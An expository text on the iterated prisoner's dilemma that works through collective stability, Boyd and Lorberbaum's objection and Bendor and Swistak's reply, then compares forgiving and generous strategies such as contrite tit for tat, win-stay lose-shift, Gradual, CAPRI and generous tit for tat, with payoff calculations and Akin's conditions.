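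To prove this, suppose that a nice strategy would never respond to a first defection in round seven. A newcomer could cooperate in every round except the seventh, earning T in that round and R in all the others, which is more than the natives earn from each other. This is true for every value of w below 1 and any payoffs that make a prisoner's dilemma, so a longer future does not protect the strategy.

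Tit for two tats fails this test because it never responds to a single defection. A newcomer that defects every other round against it, much as TESTER did in Axelrod's second tournament, averages 4 points a round, while tit for two tats averages 1.5. The newcomer would keep its advantage as it spread, because two players who alternate in step average 2 points a round against each other, more than the 1.5 that tit for two tats gets against them. Alternating players would therefore replace tit for two tats completely, and the population's average score would fall from 3 points a round to 2.

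The condition in Proposition 4 is necessary but not sufficient. It allows a response that comes late or happens only with some probability, but too weak a response will not remove the gain from defecting, which limits how many defections a generous player can leave unpunished. Under Axelrod's full characterization of collectively stable strategies, a strategy may cooperate in a given round only if defecting forever afterwards would keep a player who defected in that round from earning more in total than the natives earn from each other. In the first round at w = 0.9, a defector could get at most 14 points, compared with the natives' 30, so a nice strategy has plenty of leeway. At w = 0.5 both totals are 6, so it has none. Nice strategies have more leeway than others because they earn the most from their own kind.

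### How fast and how hard to retaliate

A slow response makes defection more attractive because the match may end before the punishment arrives. Consider a version of TFT that copies the other player's move from two rounds earlier instead of one. A defection still gains 2 points, but the expected loss from punishment falls from 3w to 3w², so w must be at least 0.82 to deter a player who alternates between defecting and accepting punishment. With a delay of five rounds, w must be at least 0.92.

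A harsher response can deter defection when the future matters less. At w = 0.6, defecting every other round scores more than steady cooperation against TFT, but less against a strategy that defects whenever the other player has defected in either of the last two rounds. Against this strategy, a newcomer that repeatedly defects once and then cooperates through two rounds of punishment gets 6.4 points, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation.

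| Response to a single defection | Smallest w for collective stability |
|---|---|
| None, as in tit for two tats | Never stable |
| One defection, as in TFT | 2/3 |
| One defection the first time, more for each repetition | No lower than 2/3 |
| Two defections | 1/2 |
| Permanent defection, as in grim trigger | 1/2 |

Escalation does not lower the threshold because it punishes the first defection no more than TFT does. At w = 0.6, a newcomer can still gain by defecting once, accepting the single round of punishment and never defecting again. Grim trigger and two-for-one retaliation both reach the lowest threshold possible for a strategy that starts by cooperating, so in this model, with these payoffs, permanent punishment adds no protection beyond two-for-one retaliation.

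Axelrod found that some soldiers in the trenches of the First World War retaliated more heavily than TFT does. Units that faced each other for weeks often tacitly agreed not to shoot to kill. He quotes a British officer who took over a quiet sector and learned that the French there never fired first but returned two shots for every one. Another soldier reported that the Germans sent back three rifle grenades for each one they received. If two computer programs both retaliated two for one, a single defection would set off retaliation that never stopped. Axelrod suggests that the soldiers' exchanges died down because not every shot hit its target and because the side that had started the trouble could choose not to escalate further.

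### Drift toward unconditional cooperation

A strategy can be collectively stable even if a newcomer scores as well as the natives. In a population of TFT players, an unconditional cooperator earns R in every round, as the natives do, because both strategies always cooperate when nobody defects. The number of unconditional cooperators can then grow by chance alone, which *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) calls neutral invasion.

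A defector who arrives later can outscore the cooperators if too few of them retaliate. If unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population and TFT players make up the rest, then at w = 0.9 a lone defector averages 50x + 14(1 − x) points. That exceeds the 30 points everyone else earns once x is above 4/9. Both types always cooperate before the defector arrives, so their behavior doesn't reveal whether x has passed that threshold.

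Defectors also create a reason to keep retaliating. TFT gets 9 points from each defector it meets and an unconditional cooperator gets none, so the regular arrival of a few defectors favours TFT. Once the unconditional cooperators have disappeared and only TFT and defectors remain, TFT can spread again if it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, the same threshold as before, assuming players meet at random. Whether cooperation lasts therefore depends on how often defectors appear and how far the population drifts in between.

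The drift becomes selection against TFT if using the strategy itself lowers a player's payoff. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a TFT player must make an effort to interpret the other player's last move, while an unconditional cooperator can ignore it. If this effort lowers TFT's payoff by 0.9 points a match, TFT breaks even with unconditional cooperation only when defectors make up a tenth of the population.

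*The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) describes a simulation by Peyton Young and Dean Foster that included TFT, always cooperate and always defect. New players using each strategy kept appearing at a low rate. Even when almost everyone played TFT at the start, random drift eventually destroyed cooperation.

Soldiers in the trenches had a way to slow this kind of decay. German snipers would fire at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British how well they could shoot and harmed no one. In the basic game, the only way for players to show that they would retaliate is to defect.

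### Boyd and Lorberbaum's objection

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy (one that makes no random choices) can avoid the gradual threat of drift, however well it is designed. Their result undermines the claim that evolution will preserve TFT once it has become common.

Their example, as Bendor and Swistak explain it, starts with a population of TFT players. A few tit for two tats players appear first. They are nice too, so nobody's score changes. Then a few suspicious TFT players arrive, who open with a defection. At w = 0.9, the row strategy scores as follows against each opponent:

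| | Against TFT | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Suspicious TFT | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

TFT punishes suspicious TFT's opening defection, suspicious TFT copies the punishment, and they take turns defecting for the rest of the match. Tit for two tats does not punish that defection, so suspicious TFT copies its cooperation and both cooperate from the second round on. Tit for two tats therefore scores more than TFT whenever any suspicious TFT players are present.

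The newcomers that defect first still do worst while TFT is common. TFT's retaliation keeps their scores down, and tit for two tats benefits from this without losing the points that TFT loses by retaliating. But if tit for two tats grows to about 65 per cent of the population, a suspicious TFT player starts to outscore the others, because it gets 32 points from each tit for two tats player.

Tit for two tats has this advantage over TFT only when w is above 2/3, because only then is steady cooperation worth more than taking turns defecting. TFT is safe from an alternating player above the same threshold. So when w is high enough to make TFT collectively stable, it is also high enough that TFT would score better against suspicious TFT by not retaliating.

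The general argument relies on situations that never arise when a strategy plays its own copy. A pure strategy always produces the same match against itself, so a newcomer can make the same moves in that match and behave differently everywhere else. A second newcomer may then create a situation in which the first newcomer acts differently from the original strategy and benefits from it. The original strategy could prevent this only by responding perfectly to every possible opponent, which no strategy can do.

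Boyd and Lorberbaum's conclusion requires that the future matters enough, that players never make mistakes, and that more than one new strategy can be present at once. It also uses a stricter standard than collective stability. According to *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, researchers went on to prove, over fifteen years, that no strategy is evolutionarily stable when players have long-term relationships.

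Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if every player always has some chance of making an error. Errors eventually produce every situation, so a strategy that never retaliates will at some point behave differently from one that does. To be stable in this setting, a strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that began with an error.

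### Bendor and Swistak's reply

Tit for two tats outscores TFT in Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, but whether TFT declines depends on how players change strategies. Suppose 90 per cent of the population plays TFT, 5 per cent tit for two tats and 5 per cent suspicious TFT. At w = 0.9, TFT averages 29.7 points, tit for two tats 29.9 and suspicious TFT 25.8. If everyone copies the highest scorer, the whole population switches to tit for two tats in the next generation.

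In Axelrod's simulated generations, each strategy grows in proportion to its score. Suspicious TFT pulls the population average down to 29.5 points. TFT does not have the top score, but it scores above that average, so its share rises to 90.6 per cent. The share of tit for two tats rises only from 5 to 5.1 per cent, while that of suspicious TFT falls to 4.4 per cent.

In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) base their reply on a standard of this kind. They call a strategy stable if its share does not shrink after a small enough invasion, even if the invaders remain. In *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, Kuhn (2025) explains how the competing definitions are related. In his notation, V(i, j) is strategy i's total score against strategy j. Each condition below must hold for every rival j of the established strategy i.

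| Definition | What strategy i must do | Does TFT qualify when w is above 2/3? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod | V(i, i) ≥ V(j, i) | Yes |
| Maynard Smith | V(i, i) > V(j, i), or a tie with V(i, j) > V(j, j) | No, always cooperate ties throughout |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | V(i, i) > V(j, i), or a tie with i scoring at least as much as j against every third strategy | No, tit for two tats does better against suspicious TFT |
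| Bendor and Swistak | V(i, i) > V(j, i), or a tie with V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j) | Yes |

Axelrod says in a note that his definition and Maynard Smith's are equivalent for nice strategies. The tie between TFT and always cooperate is a counterexample to this claim.

Bendor and Swistak's standard is easier to meet, but it does not by itself favour cooperation. Kuhn notes that strategies with any level of cooperation, from none to complete, can meet it. Bendor and Swistak therefore asked how large a share of the population each strategy needs to be stable. They proved that, under the standard evolutionary dynamic, nice and retaliatory strategies need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies, whose players earn less from each other, need a larger share, and strategies of pure defection need the largest.

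A population containing only TFT and always defect roughly illustrates the difference. At w = 0.9, TFT grows whenever it has more than 1/17 of the population, while always defect can hold its position only if it has more than 16/17. These are not the shares that the theorem requires, because it allows for every possible mix of invaders. Bendor and Swistak conclude that part of Axelrod's evolutionary argument is false but his main intuition about retaliatory cooperation is correct. Their main theorems also cover many other games in which cooperation is difficult.

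The result holds when the future is sufficiently important and strategies spread according to that dynamic. In *The Evolution of Norms*, Bendor and Swistak acknowledge that the second condition matters a great deal. They prove that no pure strategy that responds only to how its own partner has treated it can be stable under every evolutionary process, when those processes include copying the highest scorer.

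Their remedy is to punish third parties. A strategy they call conformity treats everyone as a friend at first, cooperates with friends and defects against foes. Anyone who defects against a friend or cooperates with a foe becomes a foe. Players who tolerate a defector therefore become targets too, so tit for two tats loses its advantage over TFT. With the standard payoffs and w close to 1, the most robust strategies of this type must make up two thirds of the population to be stable under any evolutionary process. They also need information about other people's matches, which players in Axelrod's game do not have.

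Without that information, a population of TFT players is still vulnerable to drift. Bendor and Swistak's 1997 theorem guarantees that TFT survives a small invasion, but unconditional cooperators can accumulate by chance until TFT's share is too small for the guarantee to apply. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer TFT to grim trigger, since both are nice and retaliate immediately.

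## Forgiveness: how cooperation is restored after a defection

TFT and grim trigger score equally well against nice opponents as long as nobody makes a mistake. If players sometimes defect by accident, their scores depend on whether and how they get back to cooperating. Two grim trigger players never cooperate again after the first accidental defection.

### What one mistake does

In the table below, two copies of each strategy have been cooperating when one defects by mistake in round 1. The move of the player who made the mistake comes first, so DC means this player defected and the other cooperated. Contrite TFT is a version of TFT that doesn't retaliate when punished for its own mistakes.

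| Two copies of | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Later average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | DC | CD | DD | DD | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | 3 |
| Contrite TFT | DC | CD | CC | CC | 3 |

If one of two grim trigger players defects by mistake in round 1, the other defects from round 2 onwards. The player who made the mistake still cooperates in round 2, because the other did not defect in round 1, but from round 3 both defect. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about half of all pairs have had their first mistake by round 35.

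After one player defects by mistake, two TFT players take turns defecting, as TFT and JOSS did in Axelrod's first tournament. A second mistake is as likely to cause mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a very long match, TFT therefore averages less than 2.5 points a round against a copy of itself.

To calculate the average, call the players A and B. B copies A's first move in round 2, A copies it back in round 3, and so on to the end of the match. B's first move starts a second chain of copies, which fills the remaining places. A chain carries cooperation until an error flips it to defection, and then carries defection until another error flips it back. In the long run each chain spends half its time on each move. Errors in one chain don't affect the other, so all four outcomes are equally likely, and each player averages

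(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The error rate does not appear in this formula because rarer errors lengthen the periods of cooperation, the feuds and the periods of mutual defection by the same factor. It does matter in a short match, because two TFT players start out cooperating. Over 200 rounds they average about 2.46 points a round if 1 per cent of moves go wrong, and 2.90 if 0.1 per cent do.

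### Contrite tit for tat

Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, credit contrite TFT to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Robert Boyd also discussed it in his 1989 paper on mistakes and evolutionary stability. The strategy keeps track of each player's *standing*, which is either good or bad:

- A player who cooperates is in good standing.
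- A player who defects stays in good standing only if it was already in good standing and the other player was not. The defection then counts as a justified punishment.
- Any other defection puts the player in bad standing.

Contrite TFT cooperates in the first round. After that it defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is not.

If one of two contrite players defects by mistake, it falls into bad standing. In the next round it cooperates, while the other player defects and keeps its good standing. Both are then in good standing and cooperate. Each has earned 5 points over the two rounds, instead of the 6 it would have earned without the mistake.

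Deliberate defectors gain nothing from this arrangement, since contrite TFT punishes every unjustified defection it sees. Against a player who always defects, it loses only the first round, as TFT does. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with unconditional defectors. New strategies kept appearing at random, and 0.1 per cent of moves went wrong. The strategies could respond to both players' last moves and standings. Contrite TFT or something close to it took over in 79 of 100 runs with T at 5.5 and 71 of 100 with T at 3.5.

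The strategy fails if the players disagree about what happened. Suppose B cooperates but A sees a defection. A defects in the next round, believing this is justified punishment. B sees an unprovoked defection and punishes it, and A takes B's punishment for a second offence. They then alternate defections, averaging 2.5 points a round each, and each believes the other is at fault. The same thing happens if a player defects without noticing, because it sees no reason for the punishment that follows.

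A contrite player has to keep track of both players' standing from round to round, because remembering a fixed number of past moves is not always enough to work it out. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that when two players have been taking turns defecting, only the one who started is in bad standing, and the start may be further back than the remembered rounds.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

When one of two win-stay, lose-shift players defects by mistake, it earns 5 points and defects again. The other earns nothing and switches to defection. In the next round both defect and earn 1 point each, so both switch back to cooperation.

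Neither player has to know who made the mistake, because mutual defection leads both to return to cooperation. This also works when a player misreads a move. A player who mistakes cooperation for defection thinks it has earned nothing and switches to defection. The other player then switches too, and after one round of mutual defection both cooperate.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, wrote that win-stay, lose-shift has a second advantage over TFT, the ability to exploit unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by mistake, it earns 5 points and so keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread by chance through a population that uses it, although they can through a population of TFT players.

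Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) is weak against a player who always defects. It alternates between cooperating, which earns it nothing, and defecting, which earns it 1 point. It averages 0.5 points a round, while the defector averages 3, the same as the defector would earn if both players cooperated.

With the standard payoffs, the player who defects by mistake loses nothing. It earns 5 + 1 = 6 points over the two rounds, the same as for two rounds of cooperation, while the other player earns 1 point instead of 6. A deliberate defection can even pay, because the 5 points come first and the match may end before the second round. Boerlijst and colleagues give the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be evolutionarily stable as

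T + wP < R + wR.

With the standard payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if 5 + w < 3 + 3w, which is false for every w below 1. At w = 0.9, a constant defector scores 31.05 points against it, while a cooperator scores 30. If T were 4 instead of 5, the strategy would be stable for w above 1/2.

Boerlijst and colleagues also describe a more cautious version, Prudent Pavlov, which waits for two rounds of mutual defection before it cooperates again. The longer punishment makes it stable with the standard payoffs when w is above about 0.62. Against a constant defector, Prudent Pavlov is exploited every third round instead of every second and averages 0.67 points a round.

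### Gradual

In *Our Meeting With Gradual*, Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu (1996) proposed a strategy that punishes each new offence more heavily than the last. Gradual cooperates until the other player defects. It then defects once and cooperates twice, whatever the other player does in those rounds. If the other player defects again after that, Gradual defects twice and then cooperates twice. It defects three times after the next offence, and so on, always followed by two cooperations. These give the other player a chance to resume cooperating.

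Over 1,000 rounds against constant defection, Gradual cooperates once at the start and then completes 42 punishments, each followed by two cooperations. It loses a point on each of those 85 cooperative moves, so it scores 915, compared with 999 for TFT and 500 for win-stay, lose-shift. Its cooperative moves become rarer as the punishments get longer.

In a tournament of twelve strategies without noise, Gradual scored 33,416 points and TFT came second with 31,411. Most of this lead, 1,593 points, came from three opponents that moved at random or repeated a fixed pattern. Defecting is the best reply to such players, and Gradual defected more than TFT, so this part of the lead did not come from restoring cooperation. Forgiveness did help against suspicious TFT, which opens with a defection. TFT and suspicious TFT took turns defecting for the whole match and earned 2,500 points each. Gradual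 punished the first defection once and did not punish suspicious TFT's retaliation, so mutual cooperation began in round four and Gradual scored 2,996.

Beaufils and colleagues took the result as evidence against Axelrod's advice not to be too clever, since Gradual has to remember the whole match. Gradual has also ranked well in later tournaments, including those in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mathieu and Delahaye, 2017).

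Gradual's growing punishments are a disadvantage when defections are accidental. Two copies of Gradual return to cooperation three rounds after their first mistake and four rounds after their second, and each further mistake adds another round of mutual defection. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, a pair makes a mistake about once every 50 rounds. By the fiftieth mistake, the pair takes 52 rounds to return to cooperation, so the next mistake is due at about the time they resume. Gradual never resets its count of past defections, however long the other player has cooperated since.

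### Repair rules with a longer memory

Contrite TFT depends on a record of standings, and win-stay, lose-shift is easy to exploit. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, looked for strategies that avoid both problems using only the moves of the last two rounds. They required that two copies of the strategy return to cooperation after a mistake, that no opponent repeatedly outscore it, and that it outscore unconditional cooperators so that the cooperators cannot spread by drift.

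No deterministic strategy that looks back only one round meets all three requirements, but four of the 65,536 that look back two rounds do. These four differ only in how they respond when both players make a mistake at once. The recommended one, TFT-ATFT, normally plays TFT. After defecting by mistake, it switches to anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the other player's last move. It returns to TFT when both players cooperate again, or if the other player keeps defecting while it cooperates.

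When one of two copies makes a mistake, the next moves are DD, CD and CC, with the erring player's move first. The player who made the mistake defects a second time because the other has just cooperated, then goes back to cooperating. The other player answers each defection with one of its own. Each earns 6 points instead of 9 over three rounds, counting the round with the mistake. Yi and colleagues put the strategy into a simulated population with the 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the previous round, and it took over the population from 99.3 per cent of the starting mixtures they tried.

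Murase and Baek extended the search to three rounds of memory. Of about 18 quintillion deterministic strategies, some 7 trillion return to cooperation with their own copies and never lose to any opponent in the long run. From these they picked one, CAPRI, that people can state as five rules:

1. *Cooperate* after three rounds of mutual cooperation.
2. *Accept* punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
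3. *Punish* the other player's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. *Recover* cooperation if either player cooperates during a period of mutual defection.
5. *Defect* in all other cases.

CAPRI restores cooperation in the same way as contrite TFT, with each player losing one point, but it needs to remember only the last three rounds instead of keeping a running record of standings. Two rounds would not be enough. Suppose that B defects, accepts one punishment and then defects again. If A remembers only the last two rounds, it sees that it defected and then cooperated, while B cooperated and then defected. A would see the same thing if it had defected by mistake and then accepted punishment, so it cooperates. B has then defected twice and been punished once, and can repeat this. If A also remembers the round before those two, it can tell that B defected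 first.

The fifth rule makes CAPRI much less forgiving toward other strategies. If TFT defects by mistake, CAPRI punishes it once and returns to cooperation, but TFT responds to the punishment with another defection. None of the first four rules applies to that sequence, so CAPRI defects, and within a few rounds both players defect every time. Murase and Baek note that CAPRI resembles grim trigger more than it resembles TFT.

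In simulations, CAPRI dominated populations of strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, across almost all the population sizes, payoffs and error rates tested. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, then allowed all deterministic strategies with up to three rounds of memory. Strategies with CAPRI's two main properties made up about one in a thousand players when everyone played everyone else. They became dominant when players were divided into groups, played only within their group and sometimes copied players from other groups.

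### Mistaken moves and misread moves

The next table compares how these rules handle the two kinds of error when each rule plays a copy of itself. Losses are totals for both players, relative to unbroken cooperation.

| Strategy | Points lost after one mistaken defection | After one misread move | Points per round against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite TFT | 2 | Players take turns defecting | 1 |
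| CAPRI | 2 | Both end up defecting | 1 |
| TFT-ATFT | 6 | Players take turns defecting | 1 |
| Gradual | 3, then 4 more each time | Cooperation returns, later each time | 0.92 over 1,000 rounds |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | Cooperation returns after two rounds | 0.5 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | Cooperation returns after three rounds | 0.67 |

Contrite TFT, CAPRI and TFT-ATFT suit errors of execution. They repair a mistake without letting a persistent defector exploit them after the first round, but they rely on the players agreeing about who defected first. TFT-ATFT and CAPRI can recover from a misread move only when another error happens to break the resulting pattern, so they cope with misread moves only if these are rare.

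The strategies Prudent Pavlov and win-stay, lose-shift cope well with errors of perception because they return to cooperation after mutual defection, regardless of who caused it. A player who always defects exploits this. Gradual handles errors of both perception and implementation, provided there are few of them.

### Mistakes against other strategies

A rule that works well with its own copies may do badly with other strategies. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift against the field of Axelrod's second tournament, with errors of execution added. Axelrod's program for rerunning the entries can add an adjustable amount of noise, according to its *Read Me (TourExec Documentation)* (1993).

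Wu and Axelrod used tournaments, simulated generations and theoretical analysis, and found that generous TFT was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite TFT was even more effective when the others had adapted. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust. The programs in the second tournament were not adapted to noise, because the entrants had written them for a game without errors.

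A match against ordinary TFT helps explain the ranking. Contrite TFT repairs its own mistakes, because it accepts TFT's punishment and TFT then copies its cooperation. If TFT makes the mistake, contrite TFT punishes it, TFT retaliates, and the two take turns defecting. Generous TFT can end a feud no matter who started it, because the feud stops as soon as generous TFT lets one defection go unpunished.

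Win-stay, lose-shift does worse. After a mistake by either player, it falls into a three-round cycle with TFT in which each player exploits the other once and both defect once. Each averages 2 points a round until another error ends the cycle.

| Strategy playing against TFT | Long-run average per round when errors are rare |
|---|---|
| Generous TFT | Close to 3 |
| Contrite TFT | 2.56 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.25 |
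| TFT | 2.25 |

Generous TFT loses this advantage when both players can correct their own mistakes. Two contrite players return to cooperation after a single punishment, without having to leave any deliberate defection unpunished. But two players with good methods of correcting errors can still fail to cooperate if their methods differ. Boerlijst and colleagues calculated the long-run result when contrite TFT plays win-stay, lose-shift with rare errors of execution. With the standard payoffs, each player averages 2.33 points a round, though either strategy would earn almost 3 against a copy of itself.

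## Generosity: how many defections can go unpunished

Generous TFT ends feuds by leaving some defections unpunished, whereas TFT forgives only after punishing. But the more defections a player ignores, the more a deliberate defector can gain.

### The ceiling for generous TFT

GTFT cooperates with probability g after each defection. In a very long match, where only the average score per round matters, a player who always cooperates with GTFT averages R = 3. A player who always defects gets T with probability g and P otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no more than 3 if

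g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

Defecting every other round is harder to deter. Each defection follows a round of cooperation, so GTFT is sure to be cooperating and the defector gets 5 points. In the next round the defector cooperates and gets 3 points if GTFT has let the defection pass, or nothing if it has not. The expected total for the two rounds is 5 + 3g, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. Defecting every other round therefore gains nothing if

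T + gR + (1 − g)S ≤ 2R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

GTFT has to meet both conditions, so with the standard payoffs it can let at most one defection in three go unpunished.

The limit on generosity is lower in shorter matches, because the match may end before a defection is punished. With continuation probability w, the second condition becomes g ≤ 1 − 2/(3w), which is about 0.26 at w = 0.9. At w = 2/3 the limit is zero, because even TFT can only just deter an alternating player.

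The ceiling also depends on the payoffs. If mutual defection earned each player 2.5 points instead of 1, the condition for resisting constant defection would become the stricter one, and g could be no higher than 0.2. In the *donation game*, a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains b. Both conditions reduce to g ≤ 1 − c/b, so a player can leave up to two thirds of defections unpunished when b is three times c.

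The other player must not know in advance which defections will go unpunished, as Discover's *Forgiveness Math* points out. Suppose a player cooperated in every third round regardless of what its opponent had just done, and the opponent knew the schedule. The opponent could defect just before each of those rounds and cooperate in the others, earning 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 points every three rounds, an average of 3.67.

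### What a little generosity buys

When one of two GTFT players defects by mistake, the other retaliates with probability 1 − g, the first then retaliates with the same probability, and so on. On average, the mistake leads to (1 − g)/g retaliatory defections. The pair loses one point for each of these and one for the mistake itself, for an average total of 1/g points. The table compares the benefit of reducing this loss through generosity with the gains available to a defector.

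| g | Retaliations after one mistake | Average for two GTFT players when 1 per cent of moves go wrong | Average for a constant defector against GTFT | Average for an alternating player against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (TFT) | No end until another mistake | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.95 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

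Most of the benefit comes from the first small amount of generosity. Raising g from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.66 points a round, while raising it from 0.2 to 1/3 adds only 0.02, but the defector's gains rise steadily with g. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2016) proves a similar result for matches between a generous player and one who almost always plays TFT. Both players' scores rise very fast as generosity increases from zero, then level off.

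Molander (1985) made the original case for generosity in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*. He showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen TFT's performance, and that some unconditional generosity can remedy this without exposing the player to exploitation. Discover gives his optimal level as one third. Two generous players do better the higher g is, so the optimal level is the highest safe one. But a player who is unsure of the payoffs, or of how long the match will last, loses very little by staying well below it.

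Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, tested the idea in a computer tournament with noise. TFT did rather poorly and generous strategies did well. Bendor and colleagues called a strategy generous if it cooperated more than its partners did, so the term describes the whole match, not the response to a single defection. TFT cannot be generous in this sense because it returns the other player's moves one for one. GTFT is usually generous when it meets players who defect.

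### From defectors to GTFT in a simulated population

Molander compared strategies in pairs, so his result did not show whether a changing population would reach the right level of generosity. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied this question in a simulation published in *Nature* in 1992. They had already argued for probabilistic strategies in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1988), because real animals make mistakes and misread each other. For example, a 0.95 chance of cooperating after cooperation can represent a player who always means to cooperate but fails 5 per cent of the time.

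The 1992 simulation had 100 reactive strategies, each described by its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates (p) and after the other player defects (q). Nowak and Sigmund drew 99 of them at random and added one by hand, (0.99, 0.01), which is TFT with a 1 per cent error rate. All began with equal shares of the population, and strategies that scored above average grew. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe what followed:

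1. The more cooperative strategies lost most of their share, and the strategy closest to always defect seemed about to take over.
2. The near-TFT strategy, after a long time at a very low level, began to spread and seemed to be the winner.
3. Much later, near-TFT declined and the strategy closest to (1, 1/3) replaced all the others.

According to Discover, defectors dominated for about 100 generations and generous TFT was firmly established after about 300.

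The long-run scores of three strategies explain the order. The table shows each row strategy's average score per round against each opponent, with g = 1/3 for GTFT.

| | Against always defect | Against near-TFT | Against GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.04 | 2.33 |
| Near-TFT | 0.99 | 2.25 | just under 3 |
| GTFT | 0.67 | 2.95 | 3.00 |

Against a defector, near-TFT earns only 0.01 points a round less than another defector would, so it can grow among defectors once it makes up about 0.8 per cent of the population, just under the 1 per cent it started with. GTFT earns 0.33 points less than a defector would, and would need a third of the population to grow without help. Once near-TFT has replaced the defectors, GTFT can spread from any starting share, because it earns 2.95 points a round against near-TFT, while near-TFT earns only 2.25 against itself.

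Sigmund compared TFT to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out. He and Nowak discovered this role by accident. In their first runs, cooperation always won, but Nowak's faulty random number generator produced TFT too often. After he corrected it, the population consistently ended up at always defect until they added a small amount of TFT. Adding it matters because strategies close to TFT are rare in a random sample. Only one strategy in 400 has p above 0.95 and q below 0.05, so about 78 per cent of samples of 99 strategies contain none.

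The simulation is good evidence that GTFT can replace TFT in a noisy world, but weaker evidence that cooperation will arise from a random starting mixture. Sigmund also doubted that GTFT's victory would last if the population could produce other kinds of strategy, such as ones with more memory.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves replaced the 100 strategies with three: always defect, near-TFT and a generous strategy that always returns cooperation. They proved, as the simulation had suggested, that the generous strategy can end up as the only survivor, given a suitable starting mixture, but only up to a maximum level of generosity. They found that some weaker forms of cooperation can still evolve above that level.

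### Akin's conditions

The ceiling of one third applies to strategies that ignore their own last move. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the general condition for nice memory-one strategies, written (1, p₂, p₃, p₄) in the usual order. He calls such a strategy *good* if no opponent can average R or more against it unless both players average exactly R. Opponents may use any strategy, however much of the match it remembers. Akin proved that a strategy is good exactly when

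p₃(T − R)/(R − S) < 1 − p₂ and p₄(T − R)/(R − P) < 1 − p₂.

With the standard payoffs, p₂ must therefore be below both 1 − 2p₃/3 and 1 − p₄. For GTFT, p₃ = 1 and p₂ = p₄ = g, so the limits on g are 1/3 and 1/2, as before.

The conditions compare what an opponent gains before the punishment with what it loses during it. A nice player stops cooperating only after the other player has defected against it. The opponent gets in an average of 1/(1 − p₂) such defections before the player stops, and each earns 2 points more than mutual cooperation would. It then has two ways to get the player to cooperate again:

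- It can cooperate. This takes an average of 1/p₃ rounds, and each costs it 3 points by comparison with mutual cooperation.
- It can go on defecting. This takes an average of 1/p₄ rounds, at a cost of 2 points each.

Against a good strategy, the opponent loses more points than it gained either way. GTFT at g = 1/3 is at the limit, because the opponent gains 3 points from an average of one and a half defections and loses 3 in one round of punishment. An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting therefore averages 3 points, as much as it would by always cooperating, while GTFT averages only 2.17. Akin classes GTFT at this setting as a Nash equilibrium strategy but not a good one, since the opponent can reduce GTFT's score without reducing its own. Win-stay, lose-shift is also at the limit with the standard payoffs.

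Akin's inequalities also connect generosity with forgiveness. A player who is slower to resume cooperation after a punishment can let more defections go unpunished. The strategy (1, 0.9, 0, 0) ignores nine defections in ten but never cooperates again after punishing one, and it is good by Akin's definition. This result requires a match long enough for permanent punishment to outweigh any early gains. At w = 0.9, always defecting against this strategy earns 31.05 points, compared with 30 for cooperating.

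Testing a nice strategy against two opponents is enough to show whether it is good. One always defects, and the other, (0, 1, 1, 1), defects only after a round of mutual cooperation. Akin showed that if the strategy is not good, at least one of them can average R or more while holding the player below R.

Murase and Baek call good strategies *partners* and contrast them with *rivals*, which never score less than the other player. TFT is both when nobody makes mistakes. When players can make mistakes, no strategy based only on the previous round is both, and GTFT is a partner but not a rival.

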